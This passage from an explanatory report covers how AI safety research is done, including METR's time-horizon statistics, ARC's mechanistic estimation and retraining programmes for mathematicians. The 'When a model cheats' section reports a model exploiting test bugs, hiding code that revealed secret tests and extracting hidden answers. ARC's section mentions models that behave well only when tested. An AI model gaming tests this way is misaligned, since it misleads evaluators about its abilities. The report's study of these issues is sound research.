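The models soon caught up. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real. The interval for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, was 8.5 to 55 hours. METR said only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

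### What the choice of curve can do

When data are this thin, the analyst's choices can affect the results. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting program. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The program had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so its curve reaches 50% only near the longest tasks, where few data constrain it. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty had inflated the strongest models' horizons.

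METR also tested other reasonable choices, mostly on Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the edge of the suite. In the oddest result, changing all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there fit it badly, and the fitting program flattens the whole curve to accommodate them. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

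The human times are also noisy. METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore probably too long, just as the highest batting averages early in a season usually fall later. The note estimates the effect of this noise by adding more of it to the times, measuring how the horizon changes, and extrapolating back to zero noise.

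| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, and adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these estimates fall within the interval of 5 to 66 hours, which is some reassurance that the interval reflects the real uncertainty. Most of them are lower than 12 hours, though, so that figure was probably high. The note warns against taking the noise adjustment too literally, since the same amount of added noise sometimes made no difference and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from leaving out a handful of public machine learning tasks that Opus 4.6 did well on. Anthropic told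 METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR thought the drop mostly showed how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that another correction works in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts. People who give up on a task would mostly have needed longer, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which supports Kwa's view that the trend is more reliable than the individual points.

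ErnestScribbler could not rule out that stronger professionals tended to take on the harder tasks, because METR hasn't released the data needed to test this. If they did, their speed would make those tasks look too short. METR would then have underestimated the horizons of the best recent models and overestimated the doubling time.

### Families, tasks and runs in one model

The correction for grouped questions widens an interval without showing where the variation comes from. A hierarchical model estimates the variation at each level, for example between families, between tasks in a family and between runs of a task. It can also give better estimates for families with little data. If an AI model has passed two out of two tasks in one family, the estimate for that family stays fairly close to the overall average, whereas 20 out of 20 would move it much further.

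Evaluators have begun to use hierarchical models. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published HiBayES, a framework for fitting them to evaluation results. *LearnLM* (2024), a study of AI tutoring, used hierarchical regressions to avoid overstating the certainty of its results, because each participant used every system several times and each expert rated every system several times.

For time horizons, the most thorough example is by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks in 79 families and 26 AI models. In METR's formula, the logarithm of human time stands in directly for a task's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead gave each task a hidden difficulty θ:

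log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

Here α is the AI model's ability, and f is a flexible curve that converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. The other two terms allow a task family or an individual task to be harder or easier than its length suggests. The statistical model also accounts for similarity between repeated runs of the same task. To check whether the extra complexity improved predictions, the researchers fitted the model to four-fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth. It predicted better than the best method METR had tried.

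The fitted curve f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so tasks that take people half an hour are only slightly harder for AI models than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian dispute that each doubling represents the same amount of progress, but not that horizons have grown exponentially.

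### What the horizon measures

Construct validity is whether a test measures what its users think it measures. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether intelligence tests do, and a confidence interval can't settle the question. A bathroom scale could give a person's weight to within a gram and still be a poor measure of health.

Misreadings of the time horizon are common enough that one of the 2025 paper's main authors wrote a correction for METR (2026). The author objects that people overstate the measurement's precision, and explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can work by itself for two hours. The two hours describe how hard the task is, and AI models usually finish a task several times faster than a person does.

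Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own coding tasks both to the people who maintained the code and to outside contractors, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour time horizon therefore refers to what someone new to a project can do in two hours, which someone who knows the code might finish in 15 minutes.

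METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since a program has to be able to score them. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance on the messier half had improved at a similar rate to performance on the rest. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. He cites OpenAI's data on its own use of AI, in which the length of the real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. These data cover only four months at one company, but evidence of this kind could show that the benchmark is a poor guide, which reanalyzing the same 228 tasks could not do.

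*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents evidence from a new round of METR evaluations. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Judgement tasks bring back the older problem of who decides what a good answer is, and human graders' scores also contain error.

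### When a model cheats

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. By cheating, METR (2026) means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

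| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest and lies far outside the lowest estimate's interval. The bootstrap doesn't capture this disagreement, because it resamples runs that have already been labelled as successes or failures and takes those labels as given. More runs would narrow each interval but leave the three estimates just as far apart. Discarding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which left almost no evidence of where the curve should fall. The interval for that estimate extends beyond 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

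None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with skills it never showed. According to METR, how much a model cheats also depends partly on the wording of the instructions, so a different prompt might have produced a different horizon for the same model.

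Experimental physicists distinguish statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from the instrument or the assumptions and which more data doesn't reduce. They usually report the two separately. METR did much the same when it published all three figures and called none of them robust. It then assessed the risk by judgement, not by a formula. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, it concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, which seems sensible.

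### Tasks, set-up and transcripts

Most of the work in an evaluation comes before and after the statistics. According to METR's page on time horizons, researchers evaluating a new model first choose a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and passes it the results of its actions. They try the model on a small set of practice tasks and fix whatever makes it fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. This is elicitation, the attempt to get the model's best performance. They run the main test only after this, on separate tasks, so that they don't adjust the set-up to the tasks they score.

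Poor elicitation usually makes a model look weaker than it is, and nothing in the results reveals the problem. If a scaffold cuts the model off before it can finish long tasks, every run will fail in the same way and the error bar will be small. In a safety evaluation, underestimating a model's abilities is the dangerous error, so METR checks afterwards whether each model had enough tokens to work with.

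The main test consists of about a thousand runs and should take a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair. Some of that time is also spent checking for cheating. Programs and language models flag suspicious runs, researchers flag others by hand, and several people then review the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary. GPT-5.6 Sol's result of 11.3 hours depends on this review as much as on the logistic curve.

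Reading transcripts can also show why a score changed. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with only 2 for o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison isn't quite fair, since o1 passed more tasks and so its failures were on harder ones. Even so, these classifications are more useful for predicting what the next model will do than a slightly more precise estimate of the time horizon.

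Task design is harder to teach than any of this. A good task needs clear instructions, a scoring program that accepts every correct solution and can't be exploited, and a difficulty at which the models perform differently. AI models aren't yet much help with designing tasks. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations, which METR researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful.

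### Where the methods came from

Hardly any of these tools came from physics. Miller's came from statistics and experimental design, and the bootstrap is also a statistical method. Kwa and colleagues say their approach was inspired by psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities, and especially by item response theory, which estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty together from who answers which questions correctly. They instead based difficulty on how long humans take, and Nguyen and Fithian partly restored the original approach. Expressing ability on an outside scale also has a precedent in education, the Lexile Framework, which does something similar for reading.

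Most of the people with documented backgrounds fit this pattern. Nguyen and Fithian work in the statistics department at Berkeley. They credit METR's March note on modelling assumptions to Alexander Barry, who describes himself as a statistician doing some work with METR. Kinniment, who studied physics, is the first contributor named on the November update and was one of Kwa's co-authors. However, the 2025 paper doesn't record who chose the statistical method.

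A physicist or mathematician could learn the formulas in this section within a few days. An experimental physicist's familiarity with systematic error is probably more useful, because the biggest uncertainties in METR's recent results were systematic. A psychologist who has spent years debating what test scores mean may start with an even larger advantage.

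## Mathematicians who enter through theory: the Alignment Research Center and the Mathematical AI Safety Institute

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to calculate a model's behaviour from its weights without running it. METR, which split off from ARC in 2023, instead measures models by running them on tasks. ARC's researchers spend much of their time on proofs, so a mathematician can start there without first becoming an experimenter. In September 2026 a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, announced a second organisation for such mathematicians, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). MAISI has no research record yet, so the evidence on whether this route works comes mostly from ARC.

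ARC objects to sampling because random tests miss rare failures. *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three things go wrong together, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ tests. Someone who knew from the model's structure that the three failures were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million tests in total, and multiply the results. ARC hopes to find much more complicated structure automatically, and then to train models to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe.

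### From one neuron to a network

The simplest case is a single neuron whose summed input x follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The neuron outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Its average output is

∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2) / √(2π) dx = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

Sampling gives a much rougher answer. The average squared output is ½, so the variance is ½ − 1/(2π), or 0.341, and the standard deviation is 0.584. After 100 samples the standard error is 0.058, and reducing it to 0.001 takes about 340,000 samples.

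Neurons in the next layer receive sums of such outputs, and those sums don't exactly follow a bell curve. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, starts with a bell curve and adds corrections. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first is the mean, and the second is the variance (or, for two variables, the covariance). The higher ones measure departures from a bell curve, and are all zero when the distribution is exactly a bell curve. The method computes each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer until it reaches the output.

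Suppose a second-layer neuron receives the difference between the independent outputs of two neurons like the one above. This difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. Treating it as a bell curve gives an average output of 0.329, but the true figure is 0.282. If the neuron instead adds fifty such outputs and subtracts fifty others, scaled to keep the variance the same, the total is much closer to a bell curve and the error falls to about 0.0003. Matching that accuracy by sampling would take more than two million samples. Including the fourth cumulant removes most of the remaining error.

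The method therefore works best on wide networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, quantified this for networks with random weights, n neurons in each layer and a fixed number of layers. To reach a typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor proportional to n. The proof requires ε to be at most about 1/n and covers only neurons whose output is a polynomial in their input. The experiments mostly used neurons like the one in the first example.

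The algorithms beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, across budgets spanning a factor of ten million. The group still had to run about 17 billion samples through the networks to know the right answers.

The proofs also improved the program. The error analysis showed that cumulants in which the same neuron appears twice don't shrink as the network gets wider, so the program has to handle them separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate handling and one related adjustment, the error stopped falling with width. They might eventually have found the same fix by trial and error, but the analysis identified which terms needed it.

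They also estimated how often an output exceeds a high threshold, which is closer to what ARC wants for safety. An event with a probability of one in 570,000 has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 5,695 samples. With a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's method estimated the probabilities of events this rare with a typical error of under 30%.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In practice, the algorithms are often slower than sampling because, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains, nobody has seriously tried to make them fast on real hardware. Random sampling is also a weak baseline for estimating the probability of rare events. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this line of work, Jacob Hilton of ARC discusses earlier experiments in which methods that use a model's internals beat naive sampling. The best estimators in those experiments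 used importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the event and then corrects for the oversampling.

### Heuristic arguments

A proof about a large network would probably be far too long to find, so ARC settles for heuristic arguments, which assume that quantities are independent until someone gives a reason they aren't. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about prime numbers. Near a million, about one number in 13.8 is prime, so if n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one n in 191. But if n is odd, so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it by a quarter, and similar corrections for the other primes bring it to about one in 145. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, yet the estimate agrees closely with actual counts.

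ARC's rule for such arguments is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough argument predicts that a model's average output is 0, but the model outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs someone tries. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. ARC's estimator would count those hundred inputs as 1 and all the others as 0, until given an explanation of why the output is always 1. This makes sense for a model that might behave well only when someone is testing it, though it seems unreasonable for an ordinary program.

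ARC calls an estimate that follows this rule mechanistic. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any kind of network there is a mechanistic method at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing, provided the method is given a short explanation of the particular network. In the first version of the principle, the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network, with too many possible questions for the explanation to list every answer. This standard is easier to meet than the one in the dispute over S₅ networks, where researchers had to prove a guaranteed level of accuracy, because a heuristic estimate only has to be close on average.

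### Trained networks

ARC compares its result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and training to the much harder inductive step. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One family of these networks takes a short list of numbers and is trained to output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these that ARC describes in detail has ten parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand, in which one neuron ends up holding x₁ − x₀ if that is positive, and the other holds x₀ − x₁ if that is positive. The active neuron shows which number is smaller. In the trained network, the weights on the two numbers differ by about one part in 2,000 where the decision is close. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the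 measured rate. Estimating the rate that accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The largest network in this family that ARC has studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One roughly tracks the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. The researchers learned enough from this to design a different network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the remaining neurons are densely connected, and small errors in the description add up, so the researchers still can't estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling can. ARC says that matching sampling's efficiency would be a major research breakthrough.

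| Network | ARC's estimate compared with sampling, for the same computing |
|---|---|
| Random, 2 hidden layers | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| Random, 4 hidden layers | Squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| Random, 8 hidden layers | Worse when it tracks fourth-order cumulants |
| Trained, 10 parameters | Much better |
| Trained, 32 parameters | About equal |
| Trained, 432 parameters | No competitive estimate |

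The random networks in the table are 256 neurons wide and have hundreds of thousands of weights, so size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. In a random network, high-order departures from the bell curve are small and the program can ignore them. Training can make a few of them large, and nobody knows in advance which ones. ARC proposes to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, gives another reason to do this. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a model's weights could end up like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless.

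He acknowledges that little of this works so far. ARC has no non-trivial, fully understood example of detecting structure and passing it to an estimator, and he says continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC's methods also assume that inputs come from a known distribution, but the messages people send to a chatbot don't. He thinks ARC can learn the distribution from samples, since nobody has trained the natural processes that produce the inputs to deceive us, but ARC has spent very little time on the details.

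Still, ARC can measure progress on the first of these problems by two numbers, the error and the amount of computation. ARC and the competition company AIcrowd have opened a contest to improve ARC's estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Outsiders can therefore compete without accepting ARC's philosophy. ARC also plans to expand. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls the agenda an "ambitious bet" and expects to spend six months pushing it forward.

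### Tsimerman's move

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, received a Fields Medal in July 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers (2026) reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman chose to leave because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and was very worried that AI could kill everyone. He had already written a paper classifying the ways this might happen with Andrew Critch, who researches cooperation between AI systems.

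The Canadian magazine Be Giant reported on 30 July that he planned to join OpenAI. In early September he announced MAISI instead. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes him as co-founder and scientific director of the institute, which it describes as independent of any company. The article doesn't mention whether he started at OpenAI or has given up the post, and it names no funders.

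MAISI will be based in the San Francisco Bay Area and will begin its first full research semester in January 2027. It plans to run much like a university mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures, and to teach newcomers existing theory. To save time, its researchers will sometimes skip peer review and publish lecture notes or blog posts. Tsimerman says he would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem before the institute opened.

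### Problems for mathematicians

Mathematicians who want to start sooner can choose from the eight open problems that *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses to introduce them to the field. Each problem is meant for people with no experience of AI safety, and answers to some would be useful to experimenters.

Levine asks when sparse autoencoders find the true directions of a network's features and when they merge features that tend to occur together. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions by representing them as directions that overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions by describing each activation as a combination of a few of them, with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients.

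A small case shows why it might merge them. Take two features at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. With the true directions, the penalty is 1 for an activation with one feature and 2 for an activation with both. With a false pair of directions, one halfway between the features and the other at right angles to it, the penalty is 1.41 in every case, if coefficients can be negative. If both features are present in more than 41% of the activations that contain either, the false pair has the lower average penalty, so minimising the penalty selects the wrong directions even with unlimited data and no noise. Researchers now mostly judge a feature by whether it looks meaningful. With a general version of this threshold, they could work out which features in a real model to distrust and whether collecting more data would help.

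Another problem is about which goal an agent learns. In a well-known experiment, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right anyway. Levine reduces this to a one-dimensional corridor and puts the coin in a random place in a small fraction ε of training episodes. The question is how the probability that the trained network follows the wrong goal depends on ε, the network's width and how the network receives its inputs.

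For the simplest policies, which only add up weighted inputs, the answer depends on how the designer encodes the inputs. Suppose a policy has two inputs, the coin's distance to the right and a constant 1, and moves right if their weighted sum is positive. In training, the coin is always five steps to the right. Starting from zero, gradient descent increases each weight in proportion to its input, so the weights are in the ratio 5 to 1. If the coin is now three steps to the left, the sum is proportional to 5 × (−3) + 1 = −14, and the agent goes left. But if the designer had measured distance in tens of steps, the ratio would be 0.5 to 1 and the sum would be proportional to 0.5 × (−0.3) + 1 = 0.85, so the agent would go right, away from the coin.

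Nobody has the corresponding answer for even the smallest networks with a hidden layer, even when ε is zero. With one, an experimenter could estimate how many varied episodes to include and how many times to repeat training before trusting the result. The answer would apply only to one corridor and one coin, and extending it to a language model would require separate experiments.

Another problem is to determine how often networks trained on a group such as S₅ learn each of its representations. A theorem that gave these probabilities for each network width and strength of weight decay would be easy to test by training a few hundred small networks and counting how many learn each representation. Of the three problems, this is probably the best first project for a mathematician who wants to test theory against data quickly.

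### Whether mathematicians are the right recruits

Tsimerman's main argument is that nobody yet has the right ideas for building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that mathematicians are comfortable working on things they don't know how to do. In a magazine article, *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026), he adds that mathematics is critical to understanding a technology's foundations rigorously. Gowers, a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematicians have suitable training and has joined MAISI's scientific advisory panel, although he says he isn't an expert and doesn't know how worried to be. He calculates that if mathematicians lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

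The multiplication is right, but the two sides disagree about the 0.1%. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do much more for safety, especially in the short term. Whether recruiting mathematicians is worthwhile also depends on what they would otherwise do. Even a small chance of helping may justify the move for someone who would have proved another theorem in number theory, but the case is weaker for someone who would have designed evaluations or worked on that treaty.

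Sceptics can object that many of the problems aren't mathematical yet, and ARC's own writing supports this objection. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", the word on which its central conjecture depends. It would like to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but its overview says nobody has turned that hope into a well-defined conjecture. The overview also calls the question of what behaviour to reward the most neglected part of the agenda. Mathematicians may be good at finding definitions, but their training doesn't teach them what people should want from an AI.

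Even clearly stated problems may be too hard. ARC's difficulty with a 432-parameter model is a bad sign for models with billions of parameters, although ARC is looking for an algorithm to analyze such models and doesn't expect a person to understand them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the sceptics' best historical example. In the 2010s it recruited mathematicians to study idealised agents using logic and decision theory. One theorem from that period shows that two programs will cooperate if they can read each other's code and each cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will. The proof avoids circularity by using Löb's theorem, a result in logic that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate, so each can prove that the other will,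 and both do. Although the cooperation theorem is correct and rather beautiful, it gives an experimenter almost nothing to measure, because a language model is not a short program that searches for proofs.

MIRI announced in 2020 that its newer research programme had made too little progress. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its priority because it thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now campaign to stop the development of superintelligence.

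MIRI's experience suggests that able people can spend years on precise questions that turn out to have little to do with the AI systems companies build. It is weaker evidence that mathematicians lack the necessary skills, since MIRI's mathematicians did prove theorems. ARC has some protection against this problem because it can test whether its estimates beat sampling on a given network. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, helped prove the theorem about cooperating programs, so people there are familiar with MIRI's history. In a discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that its answers to several doubts were "less ambiguous, more falsifiable" in 2026 than a year earlier, which should help ARC succeed or fail faster.

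Levine's problems are also precise, but precise problems may no longer be scarce. In July 2026 one AI model wrote about 200 pages of open problems for him in one night, and another checked whether they were well posed and plausibly relevant. The second model also found a gap in a published proof by Critch, who then corrected the theorem's hypothesis. If AI systems can write, check and increasingly solve such problems, skill at proving things will matter less than good judgement in choosing questions whose answers would change an experiment. Few mathematicians have had much practice at that, and MAISI's seminars will have to teach it.

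## How newcomers retrain, and where they struggle

MAISI's first semester doesn't start until January 2027, but mathematicians and physicists who want to start retraining sooner can choose among several programmes. Some teach them to write and run experiments, while others let them keep doing mostly mathematics. None of the programmes is known to have published its graduates' outcomes by academic subject, so there is no public data on whether physicists gain more from the training than biologists, for example. The programmes do publish what they teach and whom they admit, which is decent evidence of what experienced researchers think newcomers lack.

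### Learning to code or learning the theory

ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches research engineering for AI safety. ARENA (2026) describes the round that ran in May and June 2026. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks and includes a day building GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch. Participants then spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards), evaluations and a project of their own. ARENA looks for people who are likely to go into AI safety and have the technical aptitude for it, especially in Python, and gives applicants a coding test. This round had 571 applicants, and 27 people started.

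Of the 26 who finished, 12 had or were working towards doctorates, in fields that included particle physics, neuroscience and epidemiology. Only four had worked as software engineers for more than a year. On average, participants rated their skill with PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, at 4.3 out of 10 before the course and 7.0 after it. Their ratings rose from 3.7 to 6.4 for interpretability and from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluations. They guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks. Participants felt more competent after the course, but these self-assessments had no comparison group and don't measure how much their research improved.

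ARENA reported that six of its 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up when the course ended, but that all six had secured them before it began. Another six were being considered for jobs, two of them as a direct result of attending. The data science conversion programmes advertised their placement rates without separating out jobs secured before the course.

The Iliad Intensive is a month-long course for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Iliad (2026), an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, promises "more math and less coding" than ARENA. Each of the course's 20 days has its own topic, such as singular learning theory, computational mechanics or the theory of idealised agents. According to Iliad's course materials, students spend one day on engineering, learning to train a network in PyTorch,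 rent processors and track experiments. Several other days include some coding.

On the day about reinforcement learning, students could either prove theorems or do ARENA's coding exercises. Both versions cover Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the total future reward Q from an action and corrects the estimate after each step:

Q ← Q + α(r + γQ′ − Q)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, Q′ is its estimate for the best next action, γ is the discount on later rewards, and α is the size of the correction. Suppose there is only one action, it always earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The correct estimate is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If α is 0.5 and the estimate starts at 0, each step removes 5% of the remaining error, so the estimate is only 4.0 after ten steps and takes about 45 steps to reach 9.

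A newcomer who has proved that an estimate converges can work out how long it should take. A bug can produce a similar slow curve, though, and someone who has coded the estimate has probably seen this happen and has learned to test a program on a case with a known answer. An experimenter needs both kinds of knowledge, but neither the proof-based course nor the coding course has time to teach both thoroughly.

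For its first course, in April 2026, Iliad took 16 of 40 applicants. One prospective applicant had taken two calculus courses and one in probability, and had taught themselves some linear algebra and real analysis. An organiser told them this would probably have been enough in April, though the bar may rise. Iliad's three-month research fellowship is harder to get into without either substantial experience of mathematical research or a good performance at the Intensive. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), which covers its autumn programmes, says it will select people by "estimated mathematical strength".

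These programmes grew out of a pilot that Iliad ran with Principles of Intelligence, then called PIBBSS. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* (2025) offered researchers in mathematics, physics and related fields six weeks with a mentor, in London or remotely, to develop a research proposal. The stipend was $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. Neither organisation is known to have published what happened to the proposals or the people who wrote them.

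### How MATS scores applicants

MATS gives people ten weeks of research with a mentor. According to an unsigned analysis of its summer 2026 round, apparently by MATS (2026) itself, about 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers. For the empirical track, MATS had a language model grade applicants on several skills and combined the grades with this formula:

score = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S, where T = 0.50E + 0.30P + 0.20M

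R stands for research skills, S for soft skills, E for machine learning engineering, P for general software engineering and M for mathematics. Mathematics counts for 7% of the total and the two kinds of engineering together count for 28%. MATS multiplied R by 1 if an applicant's research experience was directly relevant to the projects they wanted to join, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and by 0.60 if it was distant.

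The multiplier can matter more than the mathematics score. In the following example, with invented grades out of 100, a physicist has a much better research record than a machine learning graduate:

| | Physicist, research rated distant | Same physicist, research rated adjacent | Machine learning graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills, before the multiplier | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Machine learning engineering | 40 | 40 | 80 |
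| Software engineering | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Mathematics | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Soft skills | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Total score | 56.8 | 68.0 | 65.4 |

If the grader considers the physicist's research distant, even a perfect 100 for research would raise the total only to 59.8. An interpretability project that moved the rating from distant to adjacent would add 11 points, more than the maximum for mathematics. Applying to projects closer to the physicist's old field might have the same effect.

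MATS says that its theory track mainly uses reasoning and proof, and that an applicant's background matters less than evidence that they can do hard formal work, ideally in writing that the mentors can read. Projects range from the theory of agents to whether AI systems can have moral status. ARC and Simplex both take fellows through this track. Simplex accepts applicants with either significant research experience in any field or engineering experience.

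Even here, many projects involve experiments. One group designs methods for AI systems to prove that their outputs are correct, and often pairs a theorem with an experiment on a tiny model. When MATS advertised the track in May 2026, the singular learning theory mentors wanted people who "aren't afraid to get their hands dirty with ML experiments". For empirical work, they required engineering skills at about the level of ARENA, plus research experience, which could come from another field. For theoretical work, they asked for research experience in a subject such as mathematics or theoretical physics.

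MATS reports alumni outcomes by cohort, not by background. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 survey respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. So for many respondents, MATS was useful as a credential as well as for what it taught. Respondents were probably more successful and engaged than alumni as a whole.

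MATS could probably compare backgrounds, because its analysis uses applications from five cohorts, mentors' evaluations and later publications. But comparing only the people it admitted would be misleading. A physicist who got in despite the multiplier had to be stronger on something else, so physicists might do better than other fellows even if physics training contributed nothing. The same selection effect makes lists of successful physicists unreliable.

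### What Timaeus asks for

Murfet, Hoogland and their colleagues use methods based on algebraic geometry, but in *Open Call for Research Assistants in Developmental Interpretability* (2023) they said they were leaning towards skilled experimentalists who knew nothing about singular learning theory over weaker programmers who knew some. Timaeus asked for similar people in July 2024. It recruited scientists in early 2025 and again through *Research Scientist* in January 2026, then opened a larger round that April.

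| Post | Main requirements | Knowledge of singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant, 2023 | Software development and machine learning skills | Not needed |
| Research assistant, July 2024 | Strong Python, and engineering at ARENA's level or above | A plus |
| Research scientist, early 2025 | Bachelor's degree, strong mathematics, research experience | In-depth knowledge not needed |
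| Research scientist, January 2026 | Graduate degree or equivalent, strong mathematics, research experience | Not listed |
| Theorist, April 2026 | Graduate degree in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science; able to prove theorems | In-depth knowledge not needed |

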